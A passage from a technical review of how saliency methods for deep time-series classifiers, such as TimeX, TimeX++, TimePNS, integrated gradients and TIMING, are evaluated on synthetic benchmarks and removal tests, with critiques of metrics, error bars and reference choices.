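Both segments are necessary, since removing either changes the predicted class. But the shared segment only explains why the prediction wasn't "normal", because heart attack is 7.4 times as likely as cardiac arrest with or without it. A targeted counterfactual can show this difference, since the cells to change depend on the target class.

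Doddaiah, Parvatharaju and colleagues introduced this concern to time series in *Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers* (2022). They compare a segment shared by several classes to fur in a photograph, which is evidence of an animal but doesn't help to tell a cat from a dog, fox or wolf. For each series, their method, DEMUX, fits a separate set of scores for each class. It lowers the predicted class's score at time steps that also matter for other classes, giving more weight to classes with higher predicted probability. In the example above, this would play down the segment that rules out "normal", so DEMUX is less suited to explaining why the series wasn't classified as normal.

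Doddaiah and colleagues measured how much the important steps for different classes overlap, and how well each method's scores rank steps by their effect on the prediction. On ECG5000, a set of heartbeats in five classes, they explained a three-layer fully connected classifier. The overlap between classes was 0.24% in DEMUX's maps and 7.41% in Dynamask's. DEMUX's ranking score was 0.78, and the best method's was 0.84. On PLANE, a dataset with seven classes, Dynamask had less overlap than DEMUX (3.2% against 4.3%) but a much lower ranking score (0.25 against 0.71). Low overlap is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation, especially for DEMUX, which is trained to reduce overlap.

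## Tests in which the salient cells are known

When researchers generate an artificial series, they choose which cells determine its class, so they can check whether an explanation finds those cells. The main scores of this kind for TimeX, TimeX++ and TimePNS come from four artificial datasets that Queen and colleagues built. Queen and colleagues also used a set of real heartbeats, in which the salient cells are identified from medical knowledge.

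### How the test data are built

Each artificial dataset has 5,000 series for training, 1,000 for testing and 100 for validation, in four classes. A program fills every channel with background noise and then writes a pattern over part of it. The pattern determines the class, and the cells it covers count as salient.

| Dataset | Steps × channels | What determines the class | Salient cells |
|---|---|---|---|
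| FreqShapes | 50 × 1 | whether spikes point up or down, and whether they recur every 10 or every 17 steps | the spikes |
| SeqComb-UV | 200 × 1 | two stretches of 10 to 20 steps: both rising, both falling, or one of each (the fourth class has neither) | both stretches |
| SeqComb-MV | 200 × 4 | the same, but on randomly chosen channels | both stretches, on their own channels only |
| LowVar | 200 × 2 | which channel has a stretch of low variance, and whether its values lie around −1.5 or 1.5 | that stretch |

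A typical series with trends has 30 salient cells out of 200 in SeqComb-UV and 30 out of 800 in SeqComb-MV. The AUPRC of a random map roughly equals the share of salient cells, so it is about 0.15 on SeqComb-UV and 0.04 on SeqComb-MV. In LowVar, unlike the others, the salient stretch varies less than its surroundings. Queen and colleagues consider this a harder task because a simple search for change points would not find the explanation.

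The heartbeat recordings come from 47 people in the MIT-BIH collection and are divided into 92,511 one-second windows of 360 steps each. Some beats are normal, and others show a left or right bundle branch block, a fault that delays the electrical signal to one side of the heart. Doctors diagnose both faults from the QRS complex, so its cells count as salient, and a software package locates them in each window. Queen and colleagues score explanations only for the abnormal beats. A label of "normal" may depend on the absence of a fault, which is hard to attribute to particular cells.

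### AUPRC on the five datasets

WinIT measures how the prediction changes when a generative model replaces a channel's values over a window of time. CoRTX trains a network to approximate Shapley values, using contrastive training and a small number of examples whose Shapley values have been computed. Saliency-guided training (SGT) masks cells with small gradients while the classifier is being trained, then scores cells with the plain gradient. Its results in the table are therefore for a different classifier from the one used in the other rows.

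| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.752 | 0.576 | 0.330 | 0.869 | 0.418 |
| Dynamask | 0.220 | 0.442 | 0.314 | 0.139 | 0.328 |
| WinIT | 0.507 | 0.457 | 0.281 | 0.167 | 0.305 |
| CoRTX | 0.698 | 0.564 | 0.363 | 0.498 | 0.374 |
| SGT + gradient | 0.531 | 0.573 | 0.489 | 0.345 | 0.314 |
| TimeX | 0.832 | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.472 |
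| TimeX++, original paper | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.947 | 0.660 |
| TimeX++, in the TimePNS paper | 0.829 | – | 0.666 | 0.896 | – |
| TimePNS | 0.857 | – | 0.746 | 0.919 | – |

The generators have their clearest lead on SeqComb-MV, where an explainer has to find the right channel as well as the right time. TimeX scores more than twice as high as IG there. On LowVar, the two methods' scores differ by 0.002, which is less than either method's reported error, although TimeX is ahead on AUP (0.545 against 0.483) and AUR (0.900 against 0.817). IG and all three generators score higher on LowVar than on any other dataset. IG may do well there because it uses a zero reference and every salient cell lies well away from zero, around 1.5 or −1.5.

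Queen and colleagues report that TimeX improves AUPRC by an average of 10.01% over the strongest baselines, but the result varies by dataset. In their table, TimeX leads by 8 percentage points on FreqShapes, 14 on SeqComb-UV and 20 on SeqComb-MV, and trails by 0.2 on LowVar.

*TimeX++* reports average gains over TimeX of 11.01% in AUPRC, 10.87% in AUP and 1.25% in AUR. Almost four fifths of the AUP gain comes from LowVar, where AUP rose from 0.545 to 0.806. On SeqComb-UV, AUP fell from 0.941 to 0.907. The small AUR gain includes a rise of 0.068 on SeqComb-UV and a fall of 0.067 on LowVar.

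On ECG, IG has a higher AUP than TimeX (0.595 against 0.566), but TimeX has a higher AUR (0.446 against 0.320). This means, roughly, that IG marks fewer wrong cells and TimeX covers more of the QRS complex. TimeX++ beats both on AUPRC, AUP (0.726) and AUR (0.460). But it does almost as well when trained without the classifier, so its high AUPRC is weak evidence about the classifier.

### The same tests with other classifiers

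All the scores in the previous table are for transformer classifiers. Queen and colleagues repeated three of the tests with a convolutional network (CNN) and with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and *TimeX++* did the same a year later. The table below gives the AUPRC for these tests, with the IG scores taken from *TimeX++*.

| Classifier | Dataset | IG | TimeX, 2023 paper | TimeX, 2024 paper | TimeX++ |
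|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | FreqShapes | 0.928 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| LSTM | SeqComb-MV | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.405 |
| LSTM | ECG | 0.504 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.651 |
| CNN | FreqShapes | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.749 | 0.913 |
| CNN | SeqComb-MV | 0.598 | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.782 |
| CNN | ECG | 0.495 | 0.784 | 0.640 | 0.673 |

IG's weak result on SeqComb-MV depends heavily on the classifier. Its AUPRC rises from 0.330 with the transformer to 0.598 with the CNN, while TimeX gains only 0.014, so TimeX's lead shrinks from 0.358 to 0.104. On FreqShapes with a CNN, IG beats TimeX++. The generators still lead in most rows, but the size of their lead varies with the classifier.

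TimeX also failed to converge on SeqComb-MV with the LSTM. Its AUPRC of 0.130 was the lowest of the methods tested, but its AUR of 0.475 was the highest, so ranking the methods by AUR alone would have put TimeX first despite this failure.

Queen and colleagues also randomly dropped an average of 15% of the time steps in SeqComb-MV. With a transformer adapted to irregular series, TimeX still had a higher AUPRC than IG (0.434 against 0.286) but a much lower AUR (0.196 against 0.372).

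### Where the baseline numbers come from

Four papers from 2023 to 2026 print scores for Dynamask, WinIT, CoRTX and SGT on these datasets, but the transformer scores for these methods all come from the 2023 paper, so the later papers don't independently confirm them. *TimeX++* reprints those scores to four decimals, along with the scores for IG and TimeX and all the error bars.

However, the classifiers seem to differ. Queen and colleagues report an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.972 for their FreqShapes classifier, while *TimeX++* reports 0.992. If the TimeX++ team trained new classifiers, as this suggests, its table compares scores for explanations of those classifiers with older scores for explanations of the 2023 ones. This may have little effect on the comparison, though the results with CNNs show that the effect of changing classifiers is not always small.

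Ma and colleagues also reuse the 2023 numbers for Dynamask, WinIT, CoRTX, SGT and TimeX. They leave out IG, which would have placed above TimeX on LowVar. Their scores for TimeX++ are new and lower than the published ones on all three datasets. On FreqShapes and SeqComb-MV, they are also lower than TimeX's, the method TimeX++ was designed to improve.

TimePNS has the best AUPRC on every dataset in that table. If the table used the TimeX++ scores from the original TimeX++ paper, TimePNS would come second on all three: 0.857 against 0.891 on FreqShapes, 0.746 against 0.759 on SeqComb-MV, and 0.919 against 0.947 on LowVar. It would still have the highest AUP on SeqComb-MV (0.919 against 0.878), but no longer on FreqShapes.

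Rerunning the older method is better in principle than copying its published score, because both methods can then explain the same classifiers. But the comparison is fair only if the older method is tuned as carefully as the new one, and the drop below TimeX makes that doubtful here. On each dataset, the gap between the two TimeX++ results (0.05 to 0.09) is larger than TimePNS's lead over the rerun (0.02 to 0.08). These scores therefore don't establish whether TimePNS or TimeX++ is better at finding known cells.

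Zheng and colleagues reprint the 2024 attribution scores as well as the ablations. Their August 2026 table gives the 2024 scores, rounded to three decimals, for all seven methods and five datasets. The average gains and the result of the significance test are the same. Their results with CNNs and LSTMs also match those from 2024.

*TimeX++* reran TimeX with a CNN and got 0.749 on FreqShapes, where Queen and colleagues had reported 0.994, and 0.640 on ECG, where they had reported 0.784. With the original numbers, TimeX would beat TimeX++ on both datasets. In both of these papers, the new method beats a weaker version of the older method than the one originally published. This may not be deliberate, since a team knows its own method best and has more reason to tune it.

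### Narrow error bars

Most scores in these papers have error bars between 0.001 and 0.004, which makes even small differences look certain. Queen and colleagues report theirs as standard errors over five cross-validation folds. *TimeX++* and Ma and colleagues reprint the same error bars but label them standard deviations. With five folds, a standard deviation is about 2.2 times the standard error, so the two labels cannot both be right.

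Even as standard errors, the figures are surprisingly small. On ECG, the F1 score of the classifiers has a standard error of 0.013 over the folds, but the AUPRC of TimeX has a standard error of only 0.002. If each fold had a newly trained classifier and generator, one would expect the explanations to vary at least as much as the classifiers. The published errors may instead have been computed over individual series, which would give smaller values. For example, if AUPRC varied between series with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 5,000 series would have a standard error of 0.003. This is only a guess, because the papers describe a calculation over folds.

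Either way, narrow error bars mean that the average would change little with another sample of similar series and the same procedure. They don't measure how much it would change with a new implementation, different settings or another type of classifier. The two TimeX++ results on the same datasets differ by 25 to 44 times the error that Ma and colleagues report, and the failed TimeX run on the LSTM has an error bar of only 0.0017. The ECG windows come from 47 people, so a small error over thousands of windows is weak evidence of how much the score would change with new patients.

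*TimeX++* supports its ranking with a Friedman test, which checks whether methods' ranks differ consistently across a set of cases. The result is significant (p < 0.001), but the 12 cases are not independent, because they are three measures on each of four datasets and the three measures are computed from the same maps. The test also checks only for some difference among the seven methods, so Dynamask's poor scores could contribute to a significant result even if the best two methods were equally good.

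### Whether the classifier uses the salient cells

Jang and colleagues object to this kind of test because a classifier may not rely on the cells that generated the label. If it relies on other cells, a correct explanation scores low, and a method that finds the inserted pattern scores high even though it misrepresents the classifier.

Queen and colleagues tried to guard against this by testing only on classifiers that predict well, a condition that Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer set out in 2021 for explanations of graph networks. The classifiers Queen and colleagues used have F1 scores between 0.94 and 0.98 on the artificial datasets and 0.92 on ECG. *TimeX++* makes the same argument for its own classifiers.

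This answers part of the objection. In the artificial datasets, the background noise carries no information about the class, so an accurate classifier must use at least some of the inserted cells. It doesn't have to use all of them, though. In SeqComb-UV, a classifier only needs to know whether the series contains any rising stretch and whether it contains any falling one:

| Rising stretch present? | Falling stretch present? | Class |
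|---|---|---|
| no | no | neither |
| yes | no | both rising |
| no | yes | both falling |
| yes | yes | one of each |

This classifier could be perfectly accurate, but when a series has two rising stretches, either one is enough for its prediction. A mask that keeps only one of them is sufficient and as small as possible. Suppose each stretch has 15 steps, and a saliency map gives 1 to every cell of one stretch and 0 elsewhere. Its AUPRC is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575, because it identifies half the salient cells with perfect precision and can include the rest only by selecting the whole series, which has a precision of 0.15. A method that marks both stretches would score 1.

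A strong classifier can also depend on cells that the benchmark counts as background. In FreqShapes, a classifier could tell the two spacings apart by checking whether another spike follows ten steps after the first. When the spacing is 17, that position contains only noise, but the absence of a spike there decides the class. Including that position in the map would lower its precision score, even though the classifier relies on it.

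Queen and colleagues recognise some of this redundancy and so treat AUR as less important than AUP. AUPRC is affected too, since it also falls when a map leaves out cells that the classifier didn't need. Testing on a classifier with a known formula, like the one in the pulse example, would address this directly, because the right answer would follow from the classifier instead of the data.

The objection is stronger for ECG, where the rest of the recording isn't random noise. A bundle branch block usually also changes the T wave, the slower wave that follows the QRS complex, and a classifier could use that change. If most of the abnormal beats came from a few of the 47 people, it could also recognise features of those people's heartbeats. High accuracy would not rule out either possibility.

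### Switch-Feature and State

Jang and colleagues include two older artificial datasets, Switch-Feature and State, in their tests of TIMING, their variant of IG. In both, a hidden state changes over time and determines which channel sets the label at any given time. The classifier is a one-layer recurrent network.

On Switch-Feature, the methods that fit a mask to each series agree best with the known salient cells. ExtrMask has the highest AUP, 0.978. ContraLSP has the highest AUR, 0.851, and an AUP of 0.970. TIMING has an AUP of 0.926 and an AUR of 0.434, almost the same as plain IG (0.918 and 0.433).

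The methods rank differently on State. The table also includes LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the series, and FIT, which measures how much each new observation shifts the predicted probabilities.

| Method | AUP, Switch-Feature | AUR, Switch-Feature | AUP, State | AUR, State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.918 | 0.432 | 0.926 | 0.359 |
| LIME | 0.949 | 0.391 | 0.944 | 0.333 |
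| FIT | 0.522 | 0.437 | 0.483 | 0.607 |
| Dynamask | 0.362 | 0.754 | 0.335 | 0.506 |
| ExtrMask | 0.978 | 0.745 | 0.557 | 0.012 |

ExtrMask has the best AUP on one dataset, but on the other it gives almost none of the salient cells a high score. Unsuitable settings may be the cause, since Enguehard saw a similar collapse in AUR after weakening the penalty on the replacement values. Dynamask's results depend just as much on the dataset. It has low AUP and high AUR on Switch-Feature, but an AUP of 0.878 and an AUR of 0.103 on SeqComb-UV. DeepLIFT and LIME vary much less between the two datasets, though neither has a high AUR.

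The ranking on Switch-Feature also changes when the measure is CPD, which adds up the changes in the classifier's output as the highest-scored cells are removed one at a time. TIMING leads with 0.208, followed by IG, DeepLIFT and GradSHAP (a related gradient method) at 0.196, while ExtrMask has 0.174 and ContraLSP 0.158. Jang and colleagues conclude that ExtrMask and ContraLSP match the known cells but explain the model less well. They could be right if the classifier doesn't rely on all the cells that set the label, but their conclusion assumes that CPD is a better guide than the known cells to what the classifier uses.

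The comparison leaves out TimeX and TimeX++, and Jang and colleagues did not test TIMING on FreqShapes, SeqComb or LowVar. They compared TIMING directly with the mask generators only on real data, where the salient cells are not known.

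## Tests that remove cells and watch the classifier

Real recordings rarely come with a list of salient cells, so researchers test a saliency map by removing cells in order of score and running the classifier on what is left. If the map is right, the output should change a lot when the highest-scored cells are removed and hardly at all when the lowest-scored ones are.

### Removing the lowest-scored or the highest-scored cells

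Queen and colleagues removed a growing share of the lowest-scored cells and tracked the classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random series from a class above a random series from outside it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifiers did at least as well with TimeX's scores as with Dynamask's on Epilepsy, PAM and Boiler, and the AUROC on Boiler was 27.8% higher on average. The only other comparison was removing cells in random order, so this test doesn't show how TimeX compares with integrated gradients. *TimeX++* repeated the test on the same three datasets. TimeX++'s scores gave the highest AUROC at every share of removed cells on PAM and Boiler, and the AUROC on Epilepsy did not fall.

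Removing the lowest-scored cells tests whether the remaining cells are sufficient, and both systems are trained to make them so. Removing the highest-scored cells is further from what they are trained to do. *TimeX++* removed the top 10% and filled the gaps with averages or zeros. A lower AUROC means the removal had a stronger effect. The paper also added two datasets, Wafer (sensor readings from chip manufacturing, for finding faulty wafers) and Freezer (power use, for telling two freezers apart).

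| Cells removed | Filled with | PAM | Epilepsy | Boiler | Wafer | Freezer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.980 | 0.937 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| random 10% | averages | 0.979 | 0.939 | 0.814 | 0.993 | 0.772 |
| random 10% | zeros | 0.979 | 0.940 | 0.895 | 0.992 | 0.775 |
| Dynamask's top 10% | averages | 0.778 | 0.816 | 0.808 | 0.488 | 0.452 |
| Dynamask's top 10% | zeros | 0.777 | 0.361 | 0.555 | 0.488 | 0.355 |
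| TimeX's top 10% | averages | 0.749 | 0.852 | 0.563 | 0.463 | 0.469 |
| TimeX's top 10% | zeros | 0.754 | 0.454 | 0.416 | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| TimeX++'s top 10% | averages | 0.717 | 0.845 | 0.385 | 0.410 | 0.379 |
| TimeX++'s top 10% | zeros | 0.775 | 0.355 | 0.361 | 0.400 | 0.377 |

All three methods find cells that matter far more than random ones. TimeX++ has the strongest effect in seven of the ten comparisons, but many of the differences are small compared with the error bars. On Wafer, for example, the error is 0.15 for TimeX++ and 0.27 for Dynamask with averages. The table has no row for integrated gradients. Two pairs of entries match to four decimals in both score and error, so at least one entry in each pair is probably a copying mistake. The first pair is TimeX on Wafer and TimeX on Freezer, and the second is Dynamask on Epilepsy and TimeX++ on Boiler, all with zeros.

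The choice of filling can matter more than the choice of method. On Epilepsy, replacing TimeX++'s top cells with averages lowers the AUROC to 0.845, while replacing the same cells with zeros lowers it to 0.355. Guessing would give 0.5, so at 0.355 the classifier ranks most pairs of series the wrong way round. Losing evidence alone would leave the AUROC near 0.5. Either the remaining cells count against the original class, or the classifier treats the zeros as evidence for the other class. The much weaker effect of averages suggests that the zeros are at least partly responsible.

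Jang and colleagues object to measuring accuracy or AUROC because both compare the classifier's output with the true label. If a classifier relies on a misleading pattern, removing that pattern can improve its accuracy, and a map that correctly highlights the pattern would then get a bad score. They prefer to measure how much the classifier's output changes.

### Opposite effects that cancel

The obvious way to do this is to remove the K highest-scored cells together and record the net change in the predicted class's probability:

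net change = |F(x) − F(x without its top K cells)|

Jang and colleagues point out that some cells support the prediction while others oppose it. If a map correctly ranks both kinds near the top, their effects cancel when the test removes them together. A map that instead ranks weaker cells near the top can then get a better score if those cells all affect the prediction in the same direction.

They propose adding up the changes along the way. The cumulative prediction difference (CPD) removes cells one at a time, from the highest absolute score down:

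CPD = Σ over k from 0 to K − 1 of ‖F(x without its top k cells) − F(x without its top k + 1 cells)‖₁

Here F denotes the probabilities of all classes, and the double bars mean the sum of their absolute changes. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) uses the same formula but removes the cells with the lowest absolute scores first. A good map has a high CPD and a low CPP.

With two classes, every rise in one probability is an equal fall in the other, so each removal counts twice:

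| Two removed cells | First change | Second change | Net change | CPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong, opposite directions | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| weak, same direction | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The net change favours the weak pair and CPD favours the strong one. In general, let U be the sum of all rises in the predicted class's probability and D the sum of all falls. Then, for two classes,

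CPD = 2(U + D) = 2 × net change + 4 × (the smaller of U and D)

CPD therefore differs from twice the net change only when the output moves in both directions.

An experiment by Jang and colleagues shows how much the order of removal matters. The classifier predicts whether a patient will die in hospital, using data from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. When they removed the top 10% of cells by absolute IG score, 97.4% of the predictions stayed the same. When they ranked cells by signed IG score instead, so that cells pushing in one direction came first, only 85.5% stayed the same. ExtrMask, the best of the three mask-based methods in this comparison, left 93.0% unchanged. IG had found cells that could change many predictions, but the usual ranking by absolute score obscured this.

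The net change is a sensible measure when the test removes only the cells that support the prediction. A doctor who wants to know which measurements led to a prediction of death, for example, needs those cells. It is a mistake, however, to rank signed scores by absolute value and then expect a large net change. CPD instead measures how strongly the selected cells influence the output in either direction.

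### Integrated gradients with some segments held fixed

TIMING, which Jang and colleagues propose alongside CPD, is a variant of IG. Ordinary IG with a zero reference scales the whole series up from zero, so a heartbeat keeps its shape while its amplitude grows. Jang and colleagues object that this path never breaks the relationship between neighbouring values, so it cannot be used to test what happens when a pattern is disrupted. They add that the scaled-down series may be out of distribution.

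TIMING holds randomly chosen segments at their real values and scales only the rest. Let S be a table with 1 for each cell that the method scales and 0 for each cell that it holds fixed. A point on the path is then

z(α) = α(S ⊙ x) + (1 − S) ⊙ x

and the score of a cell is

TIMING(t,d) = x(t,d) × average of ∂F(z(α))/∂x(t,d), over α from 0 to 1 and over random tables S with S(t,d) = 1

By default, TIMING draws 50 segments of 10 to 48 steps, each in a single channel. This procedure, which Jang and colleagues call a mask generator, is random and involves no learning. In the practical version, TIMING makes a new draw at each point on the path, so it needs no more gradient evaluations than IG. It took about 0.04 seconds per intensive-care record.

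TIMING's scores still rank cells, but they lose completeness, which means they no longer add up to the output. Suppose the output is a × b, and both values are 1. Along IG's path, the slope for a grows from 0 to 1 as b grows, so each value gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1. If b stays at 1 instead, the slope for a is 1 throughout, and so is its score. When TIMING holds the other value fixed half the time, each score averages 0.75, and the total is 1.5 instead of 1.

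Holding segments fixed helps only slightly on MIMIC-III. CPD over the top 50 cells was 0.342 for IG and 0.366 for TIMING, which holds segments fixed. It was between 0.350 and 0.354 when Jang and colleagues held random single cells fixed instead. The errors were about 0.02. When removed cells were filled with averages instead of zeros, IG scored 0.172 and TIMING 0.177. The gain is much larger on some other datasets, especially Boiler.

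### The comparison on intensive-care records

The main comparison uses a single-layer GRU with 200 hidden units. Each record has 32 channels and 48 hourly steps, or 1,536 cells. CPD covers the top 50 cells, about 3% of the record, while the other three measures use the top 20%. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when those cells are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those cells remain. Zeros replace all removed cells.

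| Method | CPD, K = 50 (higher is better) | Predictions unchanged (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness × 100 (higher is better) | Sufficiency × 100 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.342 | 97.4% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| TIMING | 0.366 | 97.5% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| ExtrMask | 0.204 | 93.2% | 23.4 | −8.4 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 92.1% | 12.7 | −7.1 |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 97.4% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| TimeX | 0.064 | 97.4% | −1.7 | 3.8 |
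| TimeX++ | 0.027 | 98.7% | −0.9 | 1.9 |

The gradient methods lead on CPD, and ExtrMask leads by far on comprehensiveness. Removing the cells ExtrMask ranks highest lowers the probability of the predicted class by 23.4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for IG. Its negative sufficiency score means the classifier becomes more confident when only the selected cells remain. ExtrMask therefore seems to select supporting cells and leave out opposing ones. This fits Jang and colleagues' observation that mask-based methods tend to give opposing cells a score of zero. This counts as a failure under CPD, but it is an advantage for someone who only wants the evidence behind a prediction.

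The two mask generators also do badly on the older measures, so cancellation can't explain away their poor results. Removing the cells that TimeX or TimeX++ ranks highest makes the classifier slightly more confident. Both systems train their masks to be sufficient, yet they have the two worst sufficiency scores of the 14 methods compared. This may be partly because the test fills removed cells with zeros, which neither system does in training. The generators may also have trained poorly on this dataset, which neither original paper used. TimeX has failed to converge with a recurrent classifier before, on SeqComb-MV. The comparison includes no random map, so we can't tell whether TimeX++'s CPD of 0.027 is better than chance.

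The type of classifier changes the size of the gap but not its direction. These are the CPD scores for the top 50 cells on the same records:

| Classifier | IG | TIMING | ExtrMask | TimeX | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.342 | 0.366 | 0.204 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| Transformer | 0.103 | 0.109 | 0.052 | 0.049 | 0.029 |
| CNN | 0.925 | 1.173 | 0.480 | 0.275 | 0.329 |

IG scores more than five times as high as TimeX with the GRU, but only about twice as high with a transformer, the type of classifier Queen and colleagues used to develop TimeX.

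On six real datasets with the GRU, Jang and colleagues removed the top 10% of cells and again filled the gaps with zeros:

| Dataset | IG | TIMING | ExtrMask | ContraLSP | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.549 | 0.597 | 0.305 | 0.051 | 0.074 |
| PAM | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.380 | 0.059 | 0.070 |
| Boiler | 0.752 | 1.578 | 0.400 | 0.496 | 0.208 |
| Epilepsy | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
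| Wafer | 0.500 | 0.674 | 0.202 | 0.121 | 0.000 |
| Freezer | 0.405 | 0.409 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.216 |

IG beats TimeX++ on every dataset, including when averages replace the removed cells. On Epilepsy and Freezer, TimeX++ does slightly better than both methods that fit a mask to each series. The comparison predates TimePNS, whose own removal tests measured the classifier's performance and the change in probability rather than CPD.

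Jang and colleagues also present the maps for a patient who died. IG, TIMING and two other signed methods mark lactate, which doctors recognise as a warning sign. The unsigned methods don't mark it clearly. This is weak evidence, because a map can look medically sensible without reflecting what the classifier used. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can manipulate explanations of time-series classifiers, including those from TimeX++.

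### What a high CPD rewards

CPD depends on the order of removal, even among equally strong cells. For example, a classifier might output sigmoid(1 + s), where s is the sum of the contributions of four cells. Two cells contribute +4 each and two contribute −4 each, so the output for the full series is sigmoid(1) ≈ 0.731. Removing a cell sets its contribution to zero.

| Order of removal | Output after each removal | Net change | CPD |
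|---|---|---|---|
| +, −, +, − | 0.047, 0.731, 0.047, 0.731 | 0 | 5.47 |
| +, +, −, − | 0.047, 0.001, 0.047, 0.731 | 0 | 2.92 |

Both maps select the same four cells, but alternating the signs nearly doubles the score because it keeps returning the output to the steep part of the curve. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a signed method could inflate its CPD this way and say that such methods should not use signs to set the removal order, but the formula does not enforce this rule.

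Alternating signs don't fully explain IG's lead, however. On MIMIC-III, IG's CPD fell from 0.342 to 0.248 when Jang and colleagues ranked its scores by signed value. That is still higher than ExtrMask's 0.204 and about nine times TimeX++'s 0.027.

Tied scores can lower CPD for a map that selects the right cells. With the CNN, removing ContraLSP's top 20% of cells left only 58.3% of predictions unchanged, by far the strongest effect of any method, but its CPD was the lowest, at 0.132. ContraLSP clips its mask values at 1, so many cells can share the highest score. CPD then uses only 50 of them, in an arbitrary order, even if the whole group matters.

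Removing cells one at a time also works better for some series than for others. In the sine wave with a period of 50 steps, neighbouring values never differ by more than 0.13. Setting one cell near a peak to zero creates two jumps of almost 1. A classifier that is sensitive to jumps will react, whether or not it relied on that cell. Zeroing ten scattered cells creates 20 jumps, while zeroing ten consecutive cells creates two. CPD may therefore favour scattered maps over the continuous stretches that the smoothness penalty in TimeX and TimeX++ encourages.

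The opposite error occurs when many neighbouring cells carry the same evidence. Removing one of them then has little effect, because the others still show the pattern. Removing whole segments would reduce both errors. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason for low removal scores on artificial series whose class depends on a raised stretch. The explanation methods probably marked the points where the level changes rather than the whole stretch, which limited the effect of removing single time steps.

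A perfectly sufficient mask can have a CPD of zero. In the two-channel pulse example, a mask of A3 and A4 is sufficient, but removing them one by one never changes the output, because channel B still contains the pulse. The mask does well on CPP because the output stays the same as the other ten cells are removed. CPP is therefore the fairer measure for a generator trained to produce sufficient masks.

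Such training doesn't quite optimise even CPP. The prediction loss compares the output for the original series with the output after all the dropped cells are removed, so it doesn't limit how much the output changes while they are being removed. On MIMIC-III, Jang and colleagues found that removing cells with low scores from ExtrMask and ContraLSP could still change the output considerably. Those changes might cancel out by the end, in which case the final masks would still be sufficient.

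### The reference series and the filling

IG's scores depend on the reference series. IG multiplies the average slope by the difference between the cell's value and its reference value, so with a zero reference, a cell whose value is zero always gets a score of zero. In the pulse example, A3 and A4 are both zero when there is no pulse, so IG gives them a score of zero even though they are the only cells that led to the prediction "no pulse". If the reference series contains a pulse of height 2, each of them correctly gets 0.482. TIMING also multiplies by the cell's value, so it has the same problem with cells whose value is zero.

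A removal test that fills gaps with zeros cannot detect this mistake, because replacing zero with zero changes nothing. The test and IG both treat zero as absence, which gives IG an advantage over methods trained with noise or generated values. This advantage doesn't explain IG's whole lead. When the gaps were filled with averages, IG scored 0.243 on MIMIC-III and 0.448 on PAM, compared with 0.154 and 0.291 for ExtrMask and 0.017 and 0.057 for TimeX++. However, filling with averages reduced TIMING's lead over IG on MIMIC-III from 0.048 to 0.007.

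Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TIMESLIVER*, criticize gradients and similar scores for explaining a trained classifier because they are sensitive to the reference. They instead build a classifier that needs no reference, since its internal representation gives each segment's contribution directly. This doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier, for whom the practical course is to try several references. Queen and colleagues ran IG with their software's default reference, and Jang and colleagues used zero, so neither comparison shows how well IG could do with a reference suited to the data.

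### Scores that differ between classes

The pulse classifier also shows why a removal test can work for one class and fail for another. If the series contains a pulse, setting A3 and A4 to zero sharply lowers the output. If the series has no pulse, setting any cells to zero leaves the output unchanged, so every map gets a CPD of zero, including the correct one. The average CPD over the dataset would therefore depend on how many series have a pulse, whatever the quality of the maps.

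In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in real data. They tested five explanation methods, including IG and occlusion but no mask generators, on two convolutional classifiers and four datasets. To compute their degradation score, they removed up to half the cells in steps of 2%, first starting with the lowest-scored cells and then, in a second run, with the highest-scored. The score is the predicted class's average probability in the first run minus its average in the second, so it ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

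Baer and colleagues then subtracted half the difference between the two classes' average scores from the overall score. When the classes are the same size, the result is the lower of the two averages. On Wafer, with removed cells set to zero and InceptionTime as the classifier, the score fell from 0.278 to 0.016 for occlusion and from 0.079 to 0.009 for IG. They sampled the same number of series from each class, so occlusion must have scored about 0.54 on one class and 0.02 on the other, which means almost all of its original score came from one class.

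The choice of filling can reverse the result. With random noise instead of zeros, occlusion's score on the same data and classifier was −0.204. This suggests that occlusion ranks the cells backwards, although its ranking seemed roughly correct in the test with zeros. GradSHAP scored 0.050 with zeros and 0.177 with noise, so the filling also changes which method scores better.

Baer and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn to associate particular values with particular classes. If a classifier associates zeros with class 0, replacing cells with zeros in a series from that class only confirms the prediction. Their tests with constants between −2 and 2 support this, since positive and negative values affected the classes differently. The tests don't prove that the classifier always causes such differences, because an explanation method can also be worse at explaining one class.

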